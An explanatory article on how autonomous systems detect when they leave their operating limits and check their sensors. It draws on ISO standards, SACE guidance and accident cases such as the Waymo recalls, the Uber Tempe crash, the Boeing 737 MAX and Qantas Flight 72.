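# How autonomous systems decide in expected, unexpected and unknown situations, and when they can trust what they sense

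## Expected, unexpected and unknown situations

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions with little or no moment-to-moment control by a person. Examples include driverless cars, drones, delivery robots, and software agents based on language models, which act through computer tools. All of them act on a picture of their surroundings built from sensors, maps, messages and learned models. That picture is never complete, and it is most likely to be wrong when a situation is new. Many of the well-documented examples come from automated driving, because crash investigators and regulators publish their findings.

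On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck was pulling a backwards-facing pickup truck at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A driverless Waymo car behind it wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traces the error to the persistent mismatch in orientation between the pickup and the tow truck. The company began sending corrected software to its fleet nine days after the collisions.

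Cases like this raise the questions of what a machine should do when it meets something its builders did not plan for, and how it can establish that its information is good enough before acting on it. Waymo reported no broken sensor in the Phoenix case. The software acted on a wrong prediction about the pickup, and minutes later the second car made the same mistake.

### Sense, understand, decide, act

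*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a loop with four steps. The system first senses some property of its surroundings, as a barometer measures air pressure. It then understands its surroundings by deriving more abstract properties from the sensed ones. For example, an aircraft derives altitude from pressure after correcting for air temperature and for areas of high and low pressure. The sensed and derived properties together form the system's world model, which it uses to decide on a course of action. Finally, it acts. The action changes the surroundings and the system itself, the sensors detect the change, and the loop begins again.

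An error can enter at any of these points. Ice can block a sensor. The barometer can be accurate while the weather correction is wrong, which gives the aircraft a false altitude reading. A system can also make a bad decision from a correct world model, so McDermid and colleagues propose two separate safety analyses, one for errors in the world model and one for decisions that would be undesirable even if the model were perfect. A sound decision can still fail in execution, for instance when the road is more slippery than the software assumed.

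In the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (2020), Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, traced these uncertainties through a car's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Noisy sensors pass incomplete data to imprecise algorithms. The car bases its decision on their output, and the effect of that decision depends on speed, weather and road surface. Other drivers then react to the car, which changes the scene its sensors must capture next.

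In practice it can be difficult to tell which step failed. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came upon a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. Waymo gave no cause. The detection suggests a bad decision on a good world model, but the software may have misjudged the depth, which would be an error of understanding. On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to the wrong priority for avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone. The software update addressed both.

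These hazards can arise even when every component is working properly. The main standard that addresses them for road vehicles is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It covers gaps in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, and performance limits, such as a sensor's short range. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics.

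### Situational awareness

Engineers say that a world model gives a system situational awareness. The term comes from research on pilots and other human operators, and most later work uses the definition that the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley gave it in 1995. Endsley distinguished three levels: perceiving the elements of the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. The failure in Phoenix was one of projection. Perception corresponds roughly to the sensing step of the loop, while comprehension and projection belong to the understanding step. The decision comes afterwards, so a system with good awareness can still choose badly.

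A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved more than one level. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode, with a human operator aboard, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", its label for unknown objects, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted longer, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

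Researchers who study language models use "situational awareness" in a second sense, to mean how much correct information a model has and can use about what it is and where it is running. This includes, for example, the fact that it is a language model and whether its current task is a test or a job for a real user. An agent that edits files on a company's computers needs awareness in both senses, because it can read every file correctly and still mistake the live system for a practice copy.

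### Three kinds of situation

An *expected* situation is one that the designers foresaw and that lies within the system's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions they built it for. An *unexpected* situation is of a kind they foresaw, but it lies outside the ODD or contradicts what the system predicted. An *unknown* situation is of a kind they did not foresee, so they prepared no specific detector or response for it. For a car whose ODD is city streets in dry weather, a red light is expected and a snowfall is unexpected.

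Unknown situations are mostly identified in hindsight. In 2017 Volvo began testing its automated driving systems in Australia. The systems had been trained on large mammals such as deer and elk, and they could not cope with the way kangaroos move. Burton writes only that the designers had "not necessarily anticipated" the animals. That caution is sensible, because whether a situation was anticipated depends on how broadly it is described. Volvo's designers had certainly foreseen large animals on the road, but perhaps not hopping ones. Similarly, Waymo called the Phoenix scenario rare, which leaves open whether its engineers had ever considered it. The division into expected, unexpected and unknown situations is therefore a working one. It is useful for asking what preparation a system has, but its boundaries depend on how situations are described.

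Better preparation will not eliminate unknown situations. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, give five reasons. People invent new objects after a system goes into service, and owners may not install updates. Developers leave out some unlikely events to save time and money. Successful products end up in places their developers never studied. Conditions combine in exponentially many ways, more than any testing tool can analyse. Attackers look for weaknesses that developers overlooked.

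Leaving out unlikely events is a choice, whereas the other reasons concern the limits of foresight. The Tempe crash seems to be a case of choice, because the NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, who are common in cities. Marron and colleagues still see hope for handling unknown situations. They point to motorists in Japan in 2011 who met a tsunami on the road, made U-turns and drove away.

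ISO 21448 instead sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. In the examples here, the braking car and the carnival float are invented, and the misread sign is adapted from one of ISO's examples. The towed pickup is the Phoenix case, classed as unknown on the assumption that nobody at Waymo had considered such a scenario beforehand.

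| Area | Driving example |
|---|---|
| Known, not hazardous | The car ahead brakes gently on a dry road, and the automated car stops behind it. |
| Known, hazardous | Engineers have found that the emergency braking system takes a certain road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the motorway. |
| Unknown, hazardous | A truck tows a pickup backwards, nobody on the project has considered this, and the software predicts the wrong path. |
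| Unknown, not hazardous | A carnival float that nobody has considered crosses far ahead, and the car waits for it as it would for a slow lorry. |

Developers try to shrink the two hazardous areas by changing the design, restricting its use and searching for scenarios they have missed. A scenario can move from one area to another even if nothing on the road changes. ISO notes that an insufficiency may be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life, and Waymo has known about the backwards pickup since December 2023. The four areas also don't match the three kinds of situation exactly. For example, low sun behind a traffic light can be both expected and hazardous, and a kangaroo can appear on a dry, well-mapped road that meets every stated condition of the ODD.

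Both schemes describe what the designers foresaw, not what the system recognises while it runs. Road works are among the most foreseeable situations in driving. Yet on six occasions in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones, as the company reported to NHTSA. A system can also register that something is unfamiliar without anyone having foreseen the particular object. Uber's software could do this because it had a label for objects it could not identify. The label helped little in Tempe, because the software treated such objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

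A system can also detect that something is wrong without identifying the cause. *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* treats a small gap between predicted and actual sensor readings as a sign that the world is developing as expected, and a large gap as surprise. An event in the world can cause a large gap, but so can an error in sensing or interpretation.

### Noise and ignorance

Uncertainty about an autonomous system's surroundings has two sources. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or chance, as when raindrops scatter a laser beam or a pedestrian at the kerb may or may not step out. More training data of the same kind will not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty arises when the model has been trained on too few examples of the kind of thing in front of it, and more of the right examples would reduce it.

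The same forecast can hide either. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that two cars each put the chance that a pedestrian will step out at 50 per cent. The first has thousands of closely similar cases behind it, and in half of them the pedestrian stepped out. The second has almost none, and its data fit a chance of 10 per cent and a chance of 90 per cent equally well. If *y* is 1 when the pedestrian steps out and 0 otherwise, and *p* is the true chance, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

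Var(*y*) = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var(*p*)

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Both cars have a total uncertainty of 0.25. All of it is aleatoric for the first car, while the second car has 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. More examples of such pedestrians would therefore help the second car a great deal but hardly help the first.

The boundary between chance and ignorance depends on what the system measures. If a camera is sharp enough to show which way a pedestrian is looking, the system can use that information to predict some of what had seemed like chance. Unknown situations are mainly a problem of ignorance, which a model's output may not reveal because its confidence depends partly on the same training that failed to cover those situations.

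### False alarms and misses

A detector can raise a false alarm, by reporting a hazard that is not there, or miss a hazard that is. With a given detector, designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. This choice is harder when hazards are rare, because even a low false-alarm rate can then produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 100 out of a million moments of driving contain a real emergency. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the emergencies and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other moments will produce 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and a car that brakes hard at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

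When Uber's software detected an emergency, such as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it did this because a false alarm could trigger extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. In the Tempe crash, the delay used up most of the 1.2 seconds left before impact. By then, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow full braking just to reduce the severity of a collision. The car sounded an alert and hit the woman at 39 mph. The design relied on the operator to intervene in such cases, but the operator had been looking down until about a second before impact.

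The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's system switched it off in automated mode. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. Even so, they suggest that trying to avoid false alarms removed a good chance of preventing the collision or making it less severe.

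### Performance and assurance

Performance is how well a system has done in the situations it has met. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that it will behave acceptably in use, including in situations it has rarely or never met. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, distinguishes assurance from a guarantee, because evidence can justify trust without ruling out failure. Dstl advises engineers to look for evidence against a system as well as for it, and suspects that engineers who find none have not looked hard enough. A system needs more assurance when the risk or the exposure to it is greater, so a fleet of thousands in service for years needs far more than a few machines used briefly.

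Waymo's record shows that a system can be safe on average and still fail in unusual situations. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reported company data from 170 million driverless miles that put Waymo at 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. It also reported that Waymo had recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might drive into standing water. An average over millions of mostly ordinary miles contains little information about flooded fast roads. A repair does not guarantee safety in such situations either. By 29 June 2026, all of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the new software for freeway construction zones. On 30 November, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the company had recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to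 stay stopped for police hand signals.

Assurance is easier to obtain where engineers can simplify the surroundings. London's Docklands Light Railway has run automatically for decades with a good safety record, and McDermid and colleagues attribute the success of such systems to their controlled environments, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals govern train movements. An automated car has no such protection. It is valuable because it can respond to things that nobody programmed in advance, but Dstl says this ability also makes its behaviour hard to vouch for. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe for a given use, to show that the system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context and remains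 so when it leaves that context, whether an operator has taken control or the exit was unplanned.

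## Setting the operating limits and noticing when they are crossed

A safety case that covers a system both inside and outside its operating context needs a clear line between the two. For automated road vehicles, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually known as ISO 34503, sets out how developers should draw that line. The standard sorts operating conditions into three classes. Scenery elements have a fixed location, like roads, junctions, traffic lights and even a bridge that opens for ships, since it stays in the same place when its state changes. Environmental conditions include weather, dust and smoke, light, and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself.

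Each class divides into narrower attributes, for which the developers state permitted values. A broad attribute includes every narrower attribute under it, so developers who list only "rainfall" accept rain of any intensity. If the car can cope only with light rain, they have to limit rainfall to less than 2.5 millimetres per hour. The limits are specific to a system, not a place. According to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024), they change whenever the developers change the system's sensors or design.

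A usable limit also needs a method of measurement. In *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, the British forerunner of the ISO standard, Khastgir (2020) asked developers to state the period and area over which they average rainfall, because the rain falling on the car can be much heavier than the average. Wind needs both an average and a gust value. One example in the document, from an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, sets limits of 15 metres per second for wind and 10 millimetres per hour for rain but gives no averaging period for either. It also permits standing water in "small depths only". A person supervising a trial can work with that phrase, but software needs a depth in centimetres and a sensor to measure it.

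### Combining conditions

*Defining OD and Specifying ODDs Current Practices Standards and a Systematic Approach* (Shakeri, 2024) gives an example with three road types (motorway, regional and rural) and two times of day, which make six combinations. Developers can permit some of these and exclude the rest. They can also make one limit depend on another, as in an ISO example where a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

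Without such links, a set of sensible limits can permit something plainly unsafe. Hawkins and colleagues mention a car that may drive through fog in daytime if visibility is at least 10 metres and its speed is below 60 mph. Read as separate limits, these would allow 59 mph with 10 metres of visibility. The car's stopping distance *d* depends on its speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking rate *a*:

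*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

With an illustrative reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 71 metres to stop from 59 mph. To stop within 10 metres, it would have to drive at under 19 mph. The limit is therefore a curve that links speed to visibility. Engineers often represent an ODD as a flat-sided shape in many dimensions, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) points out that such shapes cannot model nonlinear limits.

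Software can catch some mistakes in the written definition. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the ISO attributes into a template that a computer checks. In the paper's example, the template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and requires developers to state which side of the road traffic uses. The paper's definition is *restrictive*, so the ODD includes only the conditions listed, whereas a *permissive* definition includes everything that developers do not exclude. ASAM (2025), an association that writes standards for vehicle development and testing, has released OpenODD, a common machine-readable format with rules for both inclusion and exclusion.

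### Recognising the boundary

ISO expects a car to check current conditions against its operating limits as it drives, and to predict when it will reach one early enough to hand over control, continue in a reduced mode or stop. ISO 34503 does not set requirements for this monitoring. Hawkins and colleagues go further in version 1.1 of their SACE guidance, issued in July 2026, which calls the ODD the "operational domain model".

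The first step is for developers to study what lies outside the system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in. They describe the conditions they expect there, compare them with those inside the ODD, and look for hazards. For example, a storm might blow a drone out to sea and cut its radio link. If the drone did not detect that it had left its ODD, it might try to land on the water.

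The developers must then show that the machine can recognise the boundary in at least four cases: approaching it from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. One SACE example is a farm robot that can work safely in rain but not in snow. On a cold day it could pass through all four cases. The robot approaches its limit as rain turns to sleet, and crosses it when the sleet turns to snow. It approaches the limit from outside as the snow turns back to sleet, and re-enters when the sleet turns to rain.

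Recognition can fail in three ways in each case:

- **Timeliness:** the robot registers the boundary too early or too late. If it is late on the way out, it goes on working in snow.
- **Accuracy:** the robot reports a boundary that is not there, perhaps because it mistakes hail for snow, or it misses a real one.
- **Hysteresis:** the robot holds on to its last verdict for too short or too long a time. A brief lull in the snow may send it back to work, or it may stand idle long after the rain has returned.

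The consequences of a sensing mistake depend on whether it makes a robot stop or start work. A robot that can handle rain but not snow will merely stop if it mistakes rain for snow while working. If it mistakes snow for rain while waiting, it will start work in conditions it cannot handle.

Tests can check only some points on an operating boundary, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding simulation and analysis where the boundary has a complicated shape. They mention a system that can detect tumours only in patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because its training data cover no other ages. Tests on a 30-year-old and a 90-year-old would not reveal the gap between 45 and 65.

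### Proxies and margins

Sometimes no sensor measures the limit directly. In another SACE example, a car has a limit on rainfall intensity and a rain sensor that controls its wipers. The developers treat the switch to rapid wiping as the boundary. Hawkins and colleagues accept this proxy because the wipers speed up at a lower intensity than the ODD's maximum, so the car detects the boundary early. That argument depends on wiper speed matching rainfall, which may not happen if spray from a lorry triggers an unnecessary exit or if a worn sensor reads low and delays an exit the car needs to make.

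The drone example in the guidance shows how a margin works. The drone can fly in wind below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but it uses a simpler limit of 12 km/h. The gap of 3 km/h leaves room for error and delay. Hawkins and colleagues do not derive this figure, but one can estimate a suitable margin *m* by adding the largest sensor error *e* to the amount by which the wind might rise before the drone is safe. If the wind rises at a rate *r*, and the drone needs time *t*₁ to detect the boundary and *t*₂ to land, then:

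*m* = *e* + *r*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

If, for illustration, the sensor error is 1 km/h, the wind rises by 3 km/h per minute, detection takes 10 seconds and landing takes 30, the margin is 3 km/h. If landing took 90 seconds, the drone would need a margin of 6 km/h and would have to stop flying when the wind reached 9 km/h.

The simpler limit also drops the separate condition on gusts. If the drone averages its readings over several minutes, it could accept a mean wind of 11 km/h with gusts of 22 km/h, which breaks the real limit. If it reacts to every momentary reading, harmless gusts will ground it.

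### Four states and the moves between them

Hawkins and colleagues classify a system by whether it is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its limits. This gives four states, with twelve possible moves between them.

| From | To | Assessment by Hawkins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, inside | Autonomous, outside | Increased risk; the system should soon move to another state |
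| Autonomous, inside | Not autonomous, inside or outside | Should be safe if handover succeeds in time |
| Autonomous, outside | Autonomous, inside | Should be safe; developers must verify the behaviour if the system actively seeks this move |
| Autonomous, outside | Not autonomous, inside or outside | Should be safe; ends the high-risk operation |
| Not autonomous, inside or outside | Autonomous, inside | Normal; should be safe |
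| Not autonomous, inside or outside | Autonomous, outside | Should never happen; a system error |
| Not autonomous, on either side | Not autonomous, on the other side | Should be safe |

The main danger is that a system operates autonomously outside its limits. This can happen when a flash flood arrives without warning, or when the system misses the boundary. It can also happen when the system detects the boundary but nobody can take over, in which case continuing may be the safest choice. If the system misses the boundary, nothing triggers a fallback. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that if another error then occurs, whether the vehicle can still bring itself to a safe stop could be a matter of luck.

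An autonomous system can block attempts to switch it on outside its operating limits. ISO recommends that developers test this by trying to engage the automated driving system outside its ODD.

The table seems to treat ending autonomous operation as safe too readily when the system is already outside its limits. It makes handover a condition of safety only for a system that starts inside them. Yet Hawkins and colleagues themselves note that handovers tend to happen in difficult or unusual situations. The model also treats autonomy as either on or off, whereas *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research that uses ODD monitoring to trigger reduced operation before normal operation becomes unsafe.

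### Switching in and out

Conditions often hover near a limit. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that navigates itself in wide channels and hands control to its crew in narrow ones. If the width of the seaway varies, the ship may hand over control repeatedly, and something could go wrong each time. A noisy sensor can also cause repeated handovers, even if the conditions hardly change.

Suppose the drone measures the wind every ten seconds and gets these readings over two minutes, in km/h: 11.6, 12.2, 11.8, 12.3, 11.7, 12.1, 11.4, 10.8, 12.1, 11.3, 10.9, 10.7. The table shows how often the drone would switch between "inside" and "outside" under three rules, assuming each reading holds for the next ten seconds.

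| Rule | Switches | Time counted as inside |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at 12 km/h, return below 12 km/h | 8 | 80 seconds |
| Leave at 12 km/h, return below 11 km/h | 4 | 40 seconds |
| Leave at 12 km/h, return below 11 km/h after at least 90 seconds outside | 2 | 30 seconds |

The lower return threshold keeps the drone out when the reading dips to 11.8, 11.7 or 11.4. On its own, it would let the drone back in during the lull at 10.8, just before the wind picks up again. The minimum hold time keeps the drone out through that lull. Neither measure delays the drone's exit, so both fit the SACE advice to favour early recognition.

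This reduces the drone's availability from 80 of the 120 seconds to 30, although every reading is well below its real limit of 15 km/h. The loss is smaller than it looks because the original 80 seconds were split into five periods, none longer than 30 seconds. Other systems may have different drawbacks. For example, a long hold would leave the ship's crew in control after the channel had widened, when they might have other work to do.

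ISO also allows developers to build time into the limit, for example by permitting up to two minutes of heavy rain. This prevents switching during short bursts by delaying the exit, so it is suitable only if the car can drive safely through two minutes of heavy rain.

### Conditions that nobody listed

All these methods work only for conditions that someone has listed and a sensor can measure. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything in the real world. In its OpenODD concept, ASAM asked for a sharp boundary on every listed attribute but conceded that the list can never be exhaustive. Hawkins and colleagues limit their analysis of conditions outside the ODD to those that developers can imagine.

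An office robot's ODD may include walls and doors without saying what they are made of, yet a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) may fail to detect a translucent one. Hawkins and colleagues therefore advise developers to specify the material too, but somebody has to realise that it matters. Listing a condition isn't enough either. Khastgir's taxonomy included flooded roads in 2020, but the Waymo car that met floodwater in April 2026 detected it and kept going.

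Learned components make the problem harder. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that limits on the whole system do not always match the limits of the data behind a learned component. A road can meet every condition set for the system and still produce an image unlike anything in the training data. The paper also observes that developers mostly use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating domain. The two sets of limits are easier to match in a narrow task. In a railway inspection example in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts set limits on the image's brightness, rotation (up to 30 degrees either way) and shift (up to 5 millimetres). Even these limits would not exclude a correctly placed, well-lit part with an unfamiliar defect.

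One reply is that broad limits and wide margins catch more situations than their designers had in mind. A minimum visibility applies to fog, smoke and volcanic ash alike, so it could also catch an airborne substance that nobody had considered. A drone that stops flying when the wind reaches 12 km/h has some room for an unforeseen draught between two buildings. A restrictive definition appears to go further, since it places everything unlisted outside the ODD.

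This reply holds for unforeseen causes that have measurable effects, such as reduced visibility. Khastgir warns, though, that visibility describes human sight and applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. The restrictive definition helps less than it seems to. If Volvo's developers had listed only deer and elk, a kangaroo would have been outside the ODD, but the car could not have acted on that without recognising that the animal was neither. The towed pickup in Phoenix is a harder case. It need not affect any reading of rain, wind, light or speed, so a wider margin on those readings would not have revealed it. A much lower speed limit could have made the collision less severe, as it would for almost any hazard, but it would also make the car less useful.

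Operating limits therefore protect well against many unexpected situations but poorly against unknown ones, for which developers also need methods such as statistical detection of unfamiliar inputs. Margins are also limited because they allow only for errors of a foreseen size. The drone's 3 km/h margin can absorb the error of a sensor that reads slightly low, but if the sensor is blocked and reads zero, the drone's measured wind speed will stay within the limit even in a storm.

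## Checking whether a sensor can be believed

The simplest test of a measurement is a *range check*, which rejects values that the quantity cannot take, such as a wind speed of minus 5 km/h. The drone's blocked wind sensor would pass this check because zero is a possible wind speed. A *rate check* rejects changes that are too fast to be real. It would catch a drop from 11 km/h to zero in a tenth of a second, but not the same drop spread over ten minutes as ice builds up. Engineers can also look for readings that stay exactly the same, since real wind fluctuates. However, a coarse sensor may read a steady zero on a calm day.

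These checks take little computation and need only one sensor. However, they can only rule out impossible values, and many faults produce plausible ones. To catch those faults, a system must compare the reading with something else, such as a second sensor's reading or a prediction.

### Two sensors and the Boeing 737 MAX

If two sensors measure the same thing and their readings are far apart, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. It also needs a threshold for how large a difference counts as a fault, because two healthy sensors never agree exactly.

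The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. At high angles of attack, software called MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down, so that the control column would have the feel that regulations required. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), incorrect data from a single sensor could activate MCAS.

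This happened on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard. Mechanics had fitted a replacement sensor that an earlier repair had left miscalibrated, and the left and right readings differed by about 21 degrees throughout the flight. MCAS pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots corrected this with the electric trim switch, MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released the switch. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists the reliance on one sensor among the nine contributing factors that Indonesian investigators identified.

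Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after takeoff on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The French investigation agency, the BEA (2023), agreed with its Ethiopian counterpart that MCAS contributed to the accident, but argued that a fuller analysis of the crew's performance would yield more safety lessons.

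A miscalibrated sensor is hard to catch with a rate check, because its reading rises and falls with the true angle. Comparing the two sensors' readings would have caught the error easily. The 737 MAX made this comparison, and its displays were meant to show an alert when the two angles differed by more than 10 degrees for over 10 seconds. But the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge, and it only informed the pilots, while MCAS went on using the faulty sensor.

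Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, it switches off MCAS for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose this threshold to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The software does not need to identify which sensor is right, because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The FAA and Boeing tested the aircraft's stall behaviour with MCAS on and off.

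If the sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its previous output. For example, if the previous output was 4 degrees, the right sensor reads a steady 4, and the left one swings between 1 and 6, the output stays at 4.

Boeing also limited the damage that a wrong reading could do. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it must leave the pilots enough control to hold the aircraft level with the column alone. These limits matter because MCAS can still depend on one sensor if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in the other's circuit. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because a resulting false activation could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees.

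### Three sensors and Qantas Flight 72

Some systems cannot switch off when two sensors disagree. With a third sensor, they can use the median, or middle value. If two sensors read 3 and 4 degrees and a faulty third reads 50, the median is 4 degrees, while the average is 19. The median would still be 4 if the faulty sensor read 500.

Majority voting of this kind is powerful if the sensors fail independently. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that each has a probability *p* of 1 in 1,000 of failing during a flight. The probability that at least two of the three fail is:

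3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3 in a million

Suppose that on one flight in 10,000, ice blocks all three sensors. This common-cause failure is more than 30 times as likely as two or more sensors failing separately. A fourth sensor of the same type would not help. Sensors of different types, or in different places, are less likely to fail together.

Mounting sensors in different places can also cause problems. The Airbus A330 has one angle-of-attack sensor on the left of its fuselage and two close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way and outvote the left one. Airbus used the median for most other measurements, but for angle of attack its flight computers averaged the readings from the left sensor and one right-hand sensor, and used all three readings to check for errors.

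The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, describes the checks. If either of the averaged readings was too far from the median of the three, the computers ignored the current readings and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the discrepancy lasted more than one second, they rejected that source for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, they went back to averaging after the 1.2 seconds. They accepted the first new average without comparing the three readings again or applying the usual limit on how fast the value could change.

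A single short spike therefore had no effect. Two spikes could get through if the second was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air-data units began sending false spikes marked as valid. The unit was probably labelling the value of one measurement as another. Two minutes later, it sent an angle-of-attack spike of 50.6 degrees just as the flight computers finished holding the previous value for 1.2 seconds. The computers averaged the spike with the other sensor's reading of about 2.3 degrees, got about 26 degrees, and commanded the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first.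 At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

The A330 had a form of range check. If the value in use went outside −10 to +30 degrees, the computers changed to a mode without one of the two protections that pushed the nose down. A reading of 50.6 is far outside that range, but the computers applied the limit after averaging, and the average of 26 was inside it. The ATSB lists several features that could have prevented the problem or reduced its effect, including range checks and rate limits on the individual readings. It also lists a comparison between angle of attack and pitch, the angle of the aircraft's nose to the horizon. In level cruise the two are close, so an angle of attack of 50 degrees would make no sense.

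The ATSB points out that each added check makes a system more complex and can introduce new errors. Airbus had created this flaw while correcting a different problem found in flight tests. Its safety assessment covered two air-data units failing at the same time, but not one unit sending repeated spikes.

There had been little warning in service either. The same air-data unit had produced false stall warnings for 30 minutes in September 2006, with no reported effect on the flight path. Flight 72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the flaw led to a pitch-down, and that rate was within the limits for a failure of that severity. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

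### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A system can also check a sensor by comparing its reading with a prediction. For example, a car following another vehicle can use its own speed and an estimate of the other's speed to predict the distance between them a tenth of a second from now. Engineers call the measurement minus the prediction the *residual*, or *innovation*.

Whether a residual is suspicious depends on how accurate the prediction and the sensor normally are. The test therefore divides the residual by its expected spread. If *z* is the measurement, *ẑ* the prediction, *P* the variance of the prediction's error and *R* the variance of the sensor's error, the squared result is:

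*d*² = (*z* − *ẑ*)² / (*P* + *R*)

Adding the two variances assumes that the errors are independent. If the errors are also normally distributed, *d*² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 6.63 1 per cent of the time. A system that uses the 99 per cent threshold rejects any reading with a *d*² above 6.63.

Suppose the car predicts a distance of 50 metres with a variance of 1, and its sensor has a variance of 3. The sensor reads 58 metres. The residual is 8, so *d*² is 64/4 = 16, and the car rejects the reading. It would accept any reading between about 44.9 and 55.1 metres. With a much less precise sensor, whose variance was 15, *d*² would be only 64/16 = 4, and the car would accept the same reading.

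If several measurements arrive together, the test can combine them. The residuals then form a vector **r**, and a matrix **S** takes the place of the variance. It also records how far the errors tend to occur together:

*d*² = **r**ᵀ**S**⁻¹**r**

The 99 per cent threshold rises to 9.21 for two measurements and 11.34 for three.

Even when the sensor is healthy, this test's 99 per cent threshold rejects about one reading in a hundred, or one every ten seconds at ten readings a second. Losing a single reading rarely matters, because the next one arrives almost at once. Raising the threshold to 10.83 would cut false rejections to one in a thousand but widen the accepted range to about 6.6 metres on either side of the prediction.

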